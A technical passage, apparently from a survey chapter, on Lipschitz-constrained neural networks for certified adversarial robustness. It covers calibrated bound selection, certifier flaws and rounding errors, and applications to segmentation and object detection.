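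The function with the highest average can be a poor classifier. Suppose eight equally spaced inputs on a line have the labels −, −, +, −, +, −, +, +. The average is highest for a straight line with slope 1, which changes sign only once and misclassifies at least two of the eight inputs. As the alternating part in the middle gets longer, the error rate approaches one half, even though a function with Lipschitz constant 1 could classify every point correctly.

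At a very low temperature, training accuracy approaches its maximum and the model behaves like an unconstrained one. Béthune and colleagues prove that an unconstrained network whose cross-entropy approaches zero must have a Lipschitz constant that grows without limit. In an MNIST experiment, the weights grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data while validation accuracy stayed around 99%.

In one experiment on CIFAR-10, small convolutional networks of 0.4 million parameters were trained with cross-entropy, hinge and HKR losses. Changing each loss's settings moved the networks along a curve from high accuracy to high robustness. With suitable settings, a network with Lipschitz constant 1 reached 88.2% validation accuracy. A second experiment used between 2% and 100% of the training images. A low t left a large gap between training and validation accuracy, which closed only with more data.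 A high t closed the gap with less data, but accuracy levelled off at a lower value.

### Choosing L by calibration

A designer still has to pick a point on this curve. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) uses calibration to pick it automatically. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence, the highest probability it assigns to any class, matches its accuracy, so that it is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%.

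Designers usually calibrate a finished network by temperature scaling, which divides all its scores by a number T chosen to minimise cross-entropy on held-out data. The network was overconfident if T is above 1 and underconfident if T is below 1. Because this only rescales the scores, it doesn't change any certified radius.

LiST, short for Lipschitz Scaling Training, applies the correction to the bound during training. After every pass through the data, it finds T on a held-out tenth of the training set and updates

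L ← L/T.

If L is 40 and T is 1.1, the new bound is 36.4. The program divides the change equally among the network's 18 layers, and training continues under the new bound. With random initial weights, the network is underconfident, so L rises quickly at first. Once the network starts to fit the data, it becomes overconfident, and L falls until T is close to 1.

On CIFAR-10, starting values from 0.01 to 10 led to final bounds of about 35, within 3% of each other. Training stops when L has varied by less than 0.1% over 30 passes. Reaching that point took about 2,200 passes, or 15 hours on one graphics card. The program then fixes L, returns the held-out images to the training set and trains for another 100 passes. This phase improved clean and certified accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points on three data sets.

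Rescaling a trained network's scores cannot replace searching for the right Lipschitz bound L. For a network trained at L = 1, the best rescaling after training multiplied the scores by only 1.85. Among networks trained at different fixed bounds, the one trained at L = 32 was the best calibrated. A looser bound lets training find a more accurate function, and the greater accuracy justifies higher confidence.

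Chiron and colleagues prove that some Lipschitz bound L gives T = 1, assuming that T changes continuously with L. The network is underconfident when L is very small and overconfident when L is very large, so T must equal 1 somewhere in between. They have to assume continuity because training can jump from one local minimum to another.

### Results at five fixed bounds

Chiron and colleagues also trained the same architecture at fixed bounds, without an offset and for as many passes through the training data as LiST needed. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The last two columns give attack accuracy at ε = 0.5 and certified accuracy at ε = 36/255 ≈ 0.14, so they are not upper and lower bounds on the same quantity.

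| CIFAR-10 model | Clean accuracy | Calibration error | Attack accuracy, ε = 0.5 | Certified accuracy, ε = 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 63.1% | 23.0 | 47.5% | 55.9% |
| L = 4 | 78.2% | 13.5 | 51.8% | 62.1% |
| L = 16 | 85.5% | 3.2 | 46.1% | 47.2% |
| L = 32 | 86.7% | 1.6 | 41.9% | 30.8% |
| L = 128 | 88.6% | 5.5 | 32.8% | 0.8% |
| LiST, offset 0 | 86.6% | 0.8 | 43.3% | 34.5% |
| LiST, offset 3 | 76.9% | 1.2 | 53.0% | 63.1% |

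The network with L = 1 had lower clean, attack and certified accuracy than the one with L = 4, so a tighter bound does not always improve robustness. At L = 1, 89% of the correct predictions were certified, compared with 79% at L = 4. But the L = 1 network made so many more errors that its certified accuracy was 6 percentage points lower. Béthune and colleagues describe this effect, in which the default temperature combined with a Lipschitz constant of 1 gives poor accuracy.

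Above L = 4, clean accuracy keeps rising while certified accuracy collapses. A certificate at ε = 36/255 requires a margin of 0.8 at L = 4, 6.4 at L = 32 and 25.6 at L = 128. With two classes, the cross-entropy at a margin of 6.4 is below 0.002, so minimizing ordinary cross-entropy does little to produce the larger margins. The network at L = 128 still withstood the attack on 32.8% of images at the larger ε, so it is much less fragile than its lack of certificates suggests.

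LiST had the lowest calibration error, but its certified accuracy without an offset was 34.5%, about half that achieved with the fixed bound of 4. The 34.5% is uncertain because a separate table in the paper gives 25.8% for LiST on the full CIFAR-10 training set. That difference is much larger than the standard deviation of 1.8 points across the three runs behind the 34.5%.

Calibration also produces looser bounds as the data set grows. With 10,000 training images, LiST used L = 15.7 and certified 37.6%. With 50,000, it used L = 34.7 and certified 25.8%, while clean accuracy rose from 77% to 87%. More data should make robust learning easier, so a rule that converts all of the improvement into clean accuracy is poorly suited to designers who need certificates.

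The offset corrects for this. An offset of 3 raised LiST's certified accuracy to 63.1% and lowered its clean accuracy to 76.9%. The network with a fixed bound of 4 and no offset had similar accuracies, so changing the offset or the bound gives similar trade-offs. The main difference was in calibration error, which was 1.2 for LiST and 13.5 for the fixed-bound network. Temperature scaling after training could also reduce the fixed-bound network's error without changing any radius, but Chiron and colleagues compared all methods without it.

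The paper acknowledges three limitations. It does not prove that only one bound gives T = 1. The calibrated bound depends on the architecture, data augmentation and optimiser, so it doesn't carry over to other settings. The calibrated point also does not necessarily maximise certified robustness, so the designer still has to choose the offset. A similar network trained adversarially without a Lipschitz bound reached 87.0% clean accuracy and 61.9% accuracy under attack. Its accuracy under attack was higher than that of any constrained network in the table, but adversarial training provides no certificates.

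### From a target ε to the settings

These results suggest the following procedure for a designer who knows which ε the application requires.

1. Express ε in the units of the network's inputs, and check that few training points of different classes are closer together than 2ε.
2. Fix the temperature at 1 and vary L, or fix L at 1 and vary the temperature. Varying both is unnecessary.
3. Start with an offset of √2·L·ε. For ε = 0.5, this is 0.71 at L = 1 and 2.83 at L = 4.
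4. Train at several values of L/t, for example 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Keep m/L constant, so that the offset always corresponds to the same radius.
5. At the best value of L/t, try offsets two, four and ten times as large.
6. Among the models with acceptable clean accuracy, choose the one with the highest certified accuracy at ε on validation data.
7. If the application uses the probabilities, calibrate the chosen model by temperature scaling.

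This procedure takes nine training runs. The runs in step 4 can be short if the ranking of the settings is already clear. With a penalty instead of a hard bound, the designer varies λ in step 4 and uses the resulting L̂ to set the offset. With GloRo, the first choice is just ε, and the weight of the TRADES-like term replaces L/t.

The Lipschitz bound L has to be selected by certified accuracy at the required ε. Training loss is unsuitable because its curve J(L) never rises as the bound loosens. The average certified radius is also a poor criterion, because enlarging margins that are already sufficient can increase it.

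Four measurements show in which direction to move:

| Measurement | Bound too tight | Bound too loose |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | Low, and close to validation accuracy | Near 100%, and well above validation accuracy |
| T on held-out data, without an offset | Below 1 | Above 1 |
| Share of correct predictions with a certificate at ε | Nearly all | Few |
| Effect of a slightly larger L/t | Clean and certified accuracy both rise | Clean accuracy hardly rises, certified accuracy falls |

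The last row is the most reliable because the results described in the other rows have several possible causes. Few inputs may be certified also because the computable bound is far above the true constant, in which case a tighter way of calculating L̂ may help more than a smaller L. Low training accuracy can mean that the network is too small or was not trained for long enough, as may have happened to the prototype classifiers on Imagenette at the highest penalty weight. A designer should therefore check whether the training loss is still falling before loosening the bound.

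## Checking what a trained model achieves

A low training loss and a small L̂ do not show how many new inputs a model will classify correctly under perturbation. Someone who receives a trained model can find out with five checks, in this order:

1. Measure clean, certified and attack accuracy on the same test inputs, with the same distance and the same ε.
2. Recompute L̂ from the weights with a method that cannot return too low a value.
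3. Allow for rounding errors in the arithmetic that the deployed model will use.
4. Ask people whether perturbations of size ε leave the true label unchanged.
5. Compare the results with those of an adversarially trained model at the same distance and ε.

### Bracketing the true robust accuracy

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy because it counts only inputs proven robust. Attack accuracy is an upper bound because it counts all correctly classified inputs on which an attack failed, and a better attack might succeed on some of them.

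If a model has L̂ = 2 and the application requires ε = 0.5, a certificate needs a margin above √2 × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 1.41. The table gives the results for ten test inputs.

| Input | Margin | Certified radius | Attack at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 2.12 | Fails |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.59 | Fails |
| 3 | 3.4 | 1.20 | Fails |
| 4 | 2.8 | 0.99 | Fails |
| 5 | 2.0 | 0.71 | Fails |
| 6 | 1.6 | 0.57 | Fails |
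| 7 | 1.2 | 0.42 | Fails |
| 8 | 0.9 | 0.32 | Fails |
| 9 | 0.4 | 0.14 | Succeeds |
| 10 | −0.7 | None (wrong class) | Not needed |

Clean accuracy is 90%, certified accuracy is 60% and attack accuracy is 80%. The true robust accuracy is therefore between 60% and 80%, depending on whether inputs 7 and 8 are robust. The attack also tests the certifier, because a successful attack on any of the first six inputs would have shown that input's certificate to be wrong.

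Some papers report the share of predictions with a certificate, whether or not the predictions are correct. This certified rate can exceed clean accuracy. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, reports a certified rate of 82.9% on HIGGS, a two-class data set from particle physics, where clean accuracy was 71.9% and certified accuracy was 62.7%.

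The gap between the certified lower limit on robustness and the upper limit found by attacks varies a lot. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) certified 95.7% of an MNIST network's predictions at ε = 0.3. They then ran several attacks and counted a prediction as stable only if all of them failed, which gave an upper limit of 97.5%. For a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 0.141, the certified rate was 46.1%, and Murray found attacks that changed at least 33.4% of the predictions. The remaining 20.5% had neither a proof nor a counterexample, which suggests that the Lipschitz bound was loose. A designer can narrow the gap with a tighter L̂, which raises the lower limit, or with stronger attacks, which reduce the upper limit.

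The bracket applies only to the test inputs. An accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points when measured on 10,000 inputs and 1.6 points when measured on 1,000. *LipNeXt* gives 1,000 as the usual maximum for randomised smoothing because each certificate takes so long to compute.

### Bounding singular values from above

The product bound is valid only if no layer's largest singular value is underestimated. The power method approaches this value from below, so stopping it early can inflate every certified radius. In the ten-input example, suppose the true constant is 2 but the program returns 1.6. Every computed radius is then 25% too large, input 7 appears to have a radius of 0.53, and the reported certified accuracy rises to 70%. The attack would not reveal the mistake, because it failed on input 7.

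Gram iteration approaches the largest singular value from above. It starts with M₀ = W and repeatedly computes

M_{k+1} = M_kᵀ M_k.

Each round squares every singular value. After n rounds, the method computes the Frobenius norm of M_n (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), then takes the 2^n-th root to undo the squaring. The Frobenius norm is never below the largest singular value, so the result is an upper bound on the original matrix's largest singular value, however early the program stops. The bound tightens with more rounds because repeated squaring makes the largest singular value dominate the others.

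In one example, the power method starts from the vector (0.1, 1) and runs on a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.9, whose largest singular value is 1.

| Rounds | Power method | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.901 | 1.345 |
| 2 | 0.902 | 1.046 |
| 4 | 0.905 | 1.001 |

For a network with ten such layers, four rounds of the power method give L̂ = 0.37, which makes the radii 2.7 times too large. The same number of rounds of Gram iteration gives 1.01, which makes the radii 1% too small. The power method would return 0.9 however many rounds it ran if it started from the vector (0, 1).

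Each round of Gram iteration multiplies two matrices, which takes more computation than the matrix-vector products in a round of the power method. It therefore makes sense to use the power method during training and Gram iteration once at the end.

### Flaws in a working certifier

Tobler and colleagues found that errors in a certifier's code can do far more damage than an early stop. They identified three flaws in the published program for GloRo, Leino and colleagues' method, which adds a "not certified" class.

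The most serious error was in how the program rescaled vectors during the power method, which made it return values far too low for layers with small weights. To exploit it, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% clean accuracy. They then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last, which leaves the function of a ReLU network unchanged. The program reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at ε = 1.58. But Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples of that size for 8,682 certified images out of the 10,000 in the test set, so the true robust accuracy was at most about 13%.

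The second flaw was that the program certified any input whose scores were all equal, at every ε. Such an input has a margin of zero, so it should not be certified, and an attacker who knows the weights can find one by gradient descent. The third was that the computed Lipschitz constant could round to zero when the weights were very small.

To rule out such errors, they wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose checker proves that code meets a stated specification. The program calculates with exact fractions. For each pair of classes, it computes a bound by multiplying the earlier layers' bounds together, then multiplying the result by the length of the difference between the two classes' rows in the last weight matrix. It certifies a prediction if the predicted class's lead over every other class exceeds that pair's bound times ε.

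The verified program certified almost as many predictions on the MNIST network as the original GloRo program, 95.74% compared with 95.76%. Certifying each output took about 8 milliseconds. Bounding the singular values was much slower, taking 20 minutes for a Fashion-MNIST network and hours for a CIFAR-10 network. The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, and its proof assumes a few standard facts about matrices.

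### What rounding changes

The proof also assumes that the network itself computes with exact real numbers, but deployed networks round after every operation. Two inputs can then be arbitrarily close and still get scores that differ by a whole rounding step, so the rounded network has no finite Lipschitz constant.

Murray looked for pairs of inputs that break the verified certifier's guarantee in 32-bit arithmetic. He found them for all three image networks he tested, but only at radii of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. When he searched at the usual ε, starting from the certified test images, he found none.

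Someone who controls the weights can make the rounding errors that lead to false certificates much worse. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, the two changes cancel almost completely, and biases do not affect the Lipschitz bound. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding partly erases the small differences that determine the class. The altered network still had a clean accuracy of 98.3%, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found an image within that distance that the network classified differently. The same change on CIFAR-10 produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of the total.

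His remedy is to calculate a limit E on how far rounding can reduce the lead, counting both the original input and every input within ε of it. A prediction then gets a certificate only if

lead − (pair bound) · ε − E > 0 for every rival class.

A basic version of E assumes the worst case in every layer. A tighter version also runs the network once in 64-bit arithmetic to measure how large the numbers in each layer are. The table shows the certified accuracy of four networks that run in 32-bit arithmetic.

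| Data set | ε | Ignoring rounding | Basic limit | Tighter limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 62.7% | 59.1% | 62.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |

The loss is largest on CIFAR-10 because its inputs are long vectors and its ε is small. Rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers, while the allowance for perturbations grows with ε. A network with the same architecture trained on handwritten characters lost only about 1 percentage point.

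Accounting for rounding removed no certificates with 64-bit arithmetic, but the method certified nothing with 16-bit arithmetic. Murray also ran Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic with a proven limit on its rounding error. This took 20 seconds for the CIFAR-10 network, compared with tens of hours using exact fractions.

Low-precision training can affect the Lipschitz bounds of the largest models. *LipNeXt* trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, and Brau and colleagues point out that whether its Lipschitz constant is valid then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. If rounding raised the largest singular value of each of 64 matrices by 0.2%, the product bound would rise by 14%. It is therefore safer to bound the singular values of the final stored weights in higher precision than to assume they are exactly 1.

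### When the true label changes

A model that keeps its answer when a perturbation changes the true label is too insensitive, yet its stability counts towards certified accuracy.

Florian Tramèr, Jens Behrmann and colleagues showed in 2020 that this happens with real classifiers. They altered MNIST digits until people read a different digit, with changes no larger than the classifiers were built to withstand. One classifier had a certified accuracy of 87% for changes of up to 0.4 in every pixel. Its labels matched those of human labellers on only 60% of the images that an automated version of the attack produced within this limit. They also found that defences against ordinary adversarial examples made models worse on these images.

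The separation test from an earlier section can show that ε is too large. The closest MNIST training images of different classes are 0.737 apart in this distance. No classifier can label both images correctly and give each a certified radius above 0.37, so ε = 0.4 is too large for that pair. Passing the test is weaker evidence that ε is small enough, because altering an image can change its correct label without making it resemble anything in the data set.

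In 2022, Tianyu Pang and colleagues argued that robustness should not require a model's output to stay constant near each input. They proposed comparing the model's class probabilities at the perturbed input with the true class probabilities there. Nobody knows the true probabilities exactly for real images, so a designer has to approximate them.

In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues showed people attacked images that had fooled their CIFAR-10 model, the one with 74% attack accuracy that Brau and colleagues describe. They estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some of the images no longer matched their original labels. Part of the models' remaining gap to 100% therefore comes from the test itself.

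A designer can run a similar check before settling on ε. It is most informative on images that an attack has pushed towards another class as far as ε allows. If people relabel more than a few per cent of these images, ε is too large or the distance is unsuitable. An overly large ε is less of a concern in most Lipschitz experiments, which use small values. On CIFAR-10, a Euclidean ε of 36/255 allows a change of 14% of the range in one colour value of one pixel, or 0.65 grey levels in every colour value of every pixel.

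### Certified and adversarially trained models compared

The 74% figure for adversarial training is not comparable with the 81.7% certified accuracy of *LipNeXt*, because the 74% figure allows changes of up to 8 grey levels in every colour value, while the *LipNeXt* figure covers at most 0.65 grey levels in every colour value.

Euclidean results allow a fairer comparison. The largest LipNeXt model for CIFAR-10, trained with generated images, has a certified accuracy of 68.6% at ε = 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. Certified accuracy cannot rise with ε, so it is at most 55.8% at 128/255 ≈ 0.5. In 2023, Zekai Wang and colleagues reported an attack accuracy of 84.9% at 128/255 for an adversarially trained model that also used generated images, which is at least 29 percentage points higher.

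Part of this gap arises because one measure is a lower limit and the other an upper limit. But the models probably differ too. In the experiments by Chiron and colleagues, the adversarially trained network also scored 9 points higher in attack accuracy than the best Lipschitz-constrained one, a difference that loose certificates cannot explain.

The usual ImageNet test of adversarially trained models lets each colour value change by up to 4 grey levels, which corresponds to a Euclidean length of about 6. LipNeXt's certificates cover changes of Euclidean length 36/255 and 1. Logan Engstrom and colleagues released an adversarially trained network in 2019 that can be compared with LipNeXt at length 1. Its clean accuracy is 58%, and its accuracy under attacks of that size is about 51%. The LipNeXt model with 2 billion parameters has a clean accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4%.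 Stronger attacks might lower the 51%, but the 17-point difference in clean accuracy does not depend on attacks or certificates.

These figures favour adversarial training, unless the application requires a proof of robustness.

### Segmentation

In semantic segmentation, a model assigns a class to every pixel, such as "road" or "pedestrian". In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) built a network for this task from layers with a Lipschitz bound. Each pixel has its own margin and therefore its own certified radius.

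An attacker has to change the predictions for all the targeted pixels with one perturbation, so certifying the pixels together gives a stronger guarantee than certifying them separately. A perturbation of size ε can move the scores of all pixels together by at most L·ε, and squared changes to different pixels add up. The attacker can therefore change the predictions for a set of pixels only if their squared radii add up to at most ε². Suppose four pixels have radii of 0.06, 0.07, 0.08 and 0.09, and ε = 0.1. Each radius is below ε, so separate certificates cannot rule out changes to all four predictions. The joint certificate shows that at most two can change, because the two smallest squared radii add up to 0.0085 and the three smallest to 0.0149, while ε² is 0.01. Sorting the pixels by radius gives the worst case for a whole image almost instantly.

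The table compares this certificate with SegCertify, a version of randomised smoothing, on street scenes from the Cityscapes data set. It shows the share of pixels that each method certifies as correct.

| Method | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.17 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound | 81.8% | 77.3% | About 0.1 s |
| SegCertify, best setting | 83.1% | 84.8% | About 60 s |

Smoothing certified more pixels, especially at the larger ε, but took about 600 times as long. The smoothing results come from an unconstrained network and only 100 images, while the Lipschitz results cover the whole test set. When Massena and colleagues applied both certificates to the same Lipschitz network on a second data set, smoothing needed more than 1,000 noisy copies of each image to do better.

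The perturbations are very small. A Cityscapes image has 1,024 × 1,024 pixels with three colour values each, so a perturbation of ε = 0.1 spread evenly changes each value by 0.014 grey levels. The guarantees also weaken quickly as ε grows. A network that marks polyps in endoscopy images was certified to miss at most 61% of polyp pixels at ε = 0.1 and at most 87% at ε = 0.3. The true worst case may be better, because the bound allows score changes that no input can produce. On pet photographs, the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack widened as ε grew.

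Massena and colleagues describe the extra training time as limited. Certification adds almost nothing to the time needed to run the network.

### Object detection

An object detector draws boxes around objects and names them. *LipSSD* applies Lipschitz-bounded layers to SSD, a widely used detector, but leaves the part that positions the boxes unconstrained. This part and the later step that removes overlapping boxes make robustness difficult to certify, so the paper only tests the detector against attacks.

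The usual measure is mean average precision, which combines the share of objects found with the share of detections that are right. A detection counts as right if its box overlaps the true box enough. The table gives this score in per cent for clean images and under two attacks, one on the classes and one on the box positions. The data sets contain everyday objects (Pascal VOC), road traffic (KITTI) and runways seen from approaching aircraft (LARD). A scaled version of LipSSD has a looser Lipschitz bound.

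| Data set and ε | Detector | Clean | Attack on classes | Attack on positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, ε = 3 | SSD | 78.7 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| | Scaled LipSSD | 65.1 | 7.4 | 16.4 |
| | LipSSD | 56.6 | 16.6 | 33.2 |
| KITTI, ε = 1 | SSD | 79.8 | 22.9 | 27.5 |
| | Scaled LipSSD | 80.0 | 53.8 | 63.8 |
| | LipSSD | 76.8 | 65.3 | 70.4 |
| LARD, ε = 1 | SSD | 95.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| | Scaled LipSSD | 95.4 | 17.2 | 15.4 |
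| | LipSSD | 94.8 | 22.4 | 20.3 |

How much the Lipschitz constraint lowers clean performance depends on the task. LipSSD lost 22 points on Pascal VOC (20 classes), 3 on KITTI (three classes) and almost none on LARD (one class). The constraint also prevents the use of the usual pretrained weights, which may contribute to the loss on Pascal VOC. On LARD, the attacks still removed most of the correct detections.

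Combining adversarial training with the Lipschitz constraint improved robustness to an attack not used in training. At ε = 5 on Pascal VOC, the combination scored 53.7 under an attack that changes the objects' labels, while an SSD with adversarial training alone scored 38.4. The combination scored slightly lower than that SSD under the two attacks used in training, for example 31.9 against 33.3 for box positions. It also scored lower on clean images, 61.2 against 64.1.

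Training LipSSD took about twice as long as training SSD. The trained weights fit into ordinary convolutional layers, so the constraint does not slow down detection.
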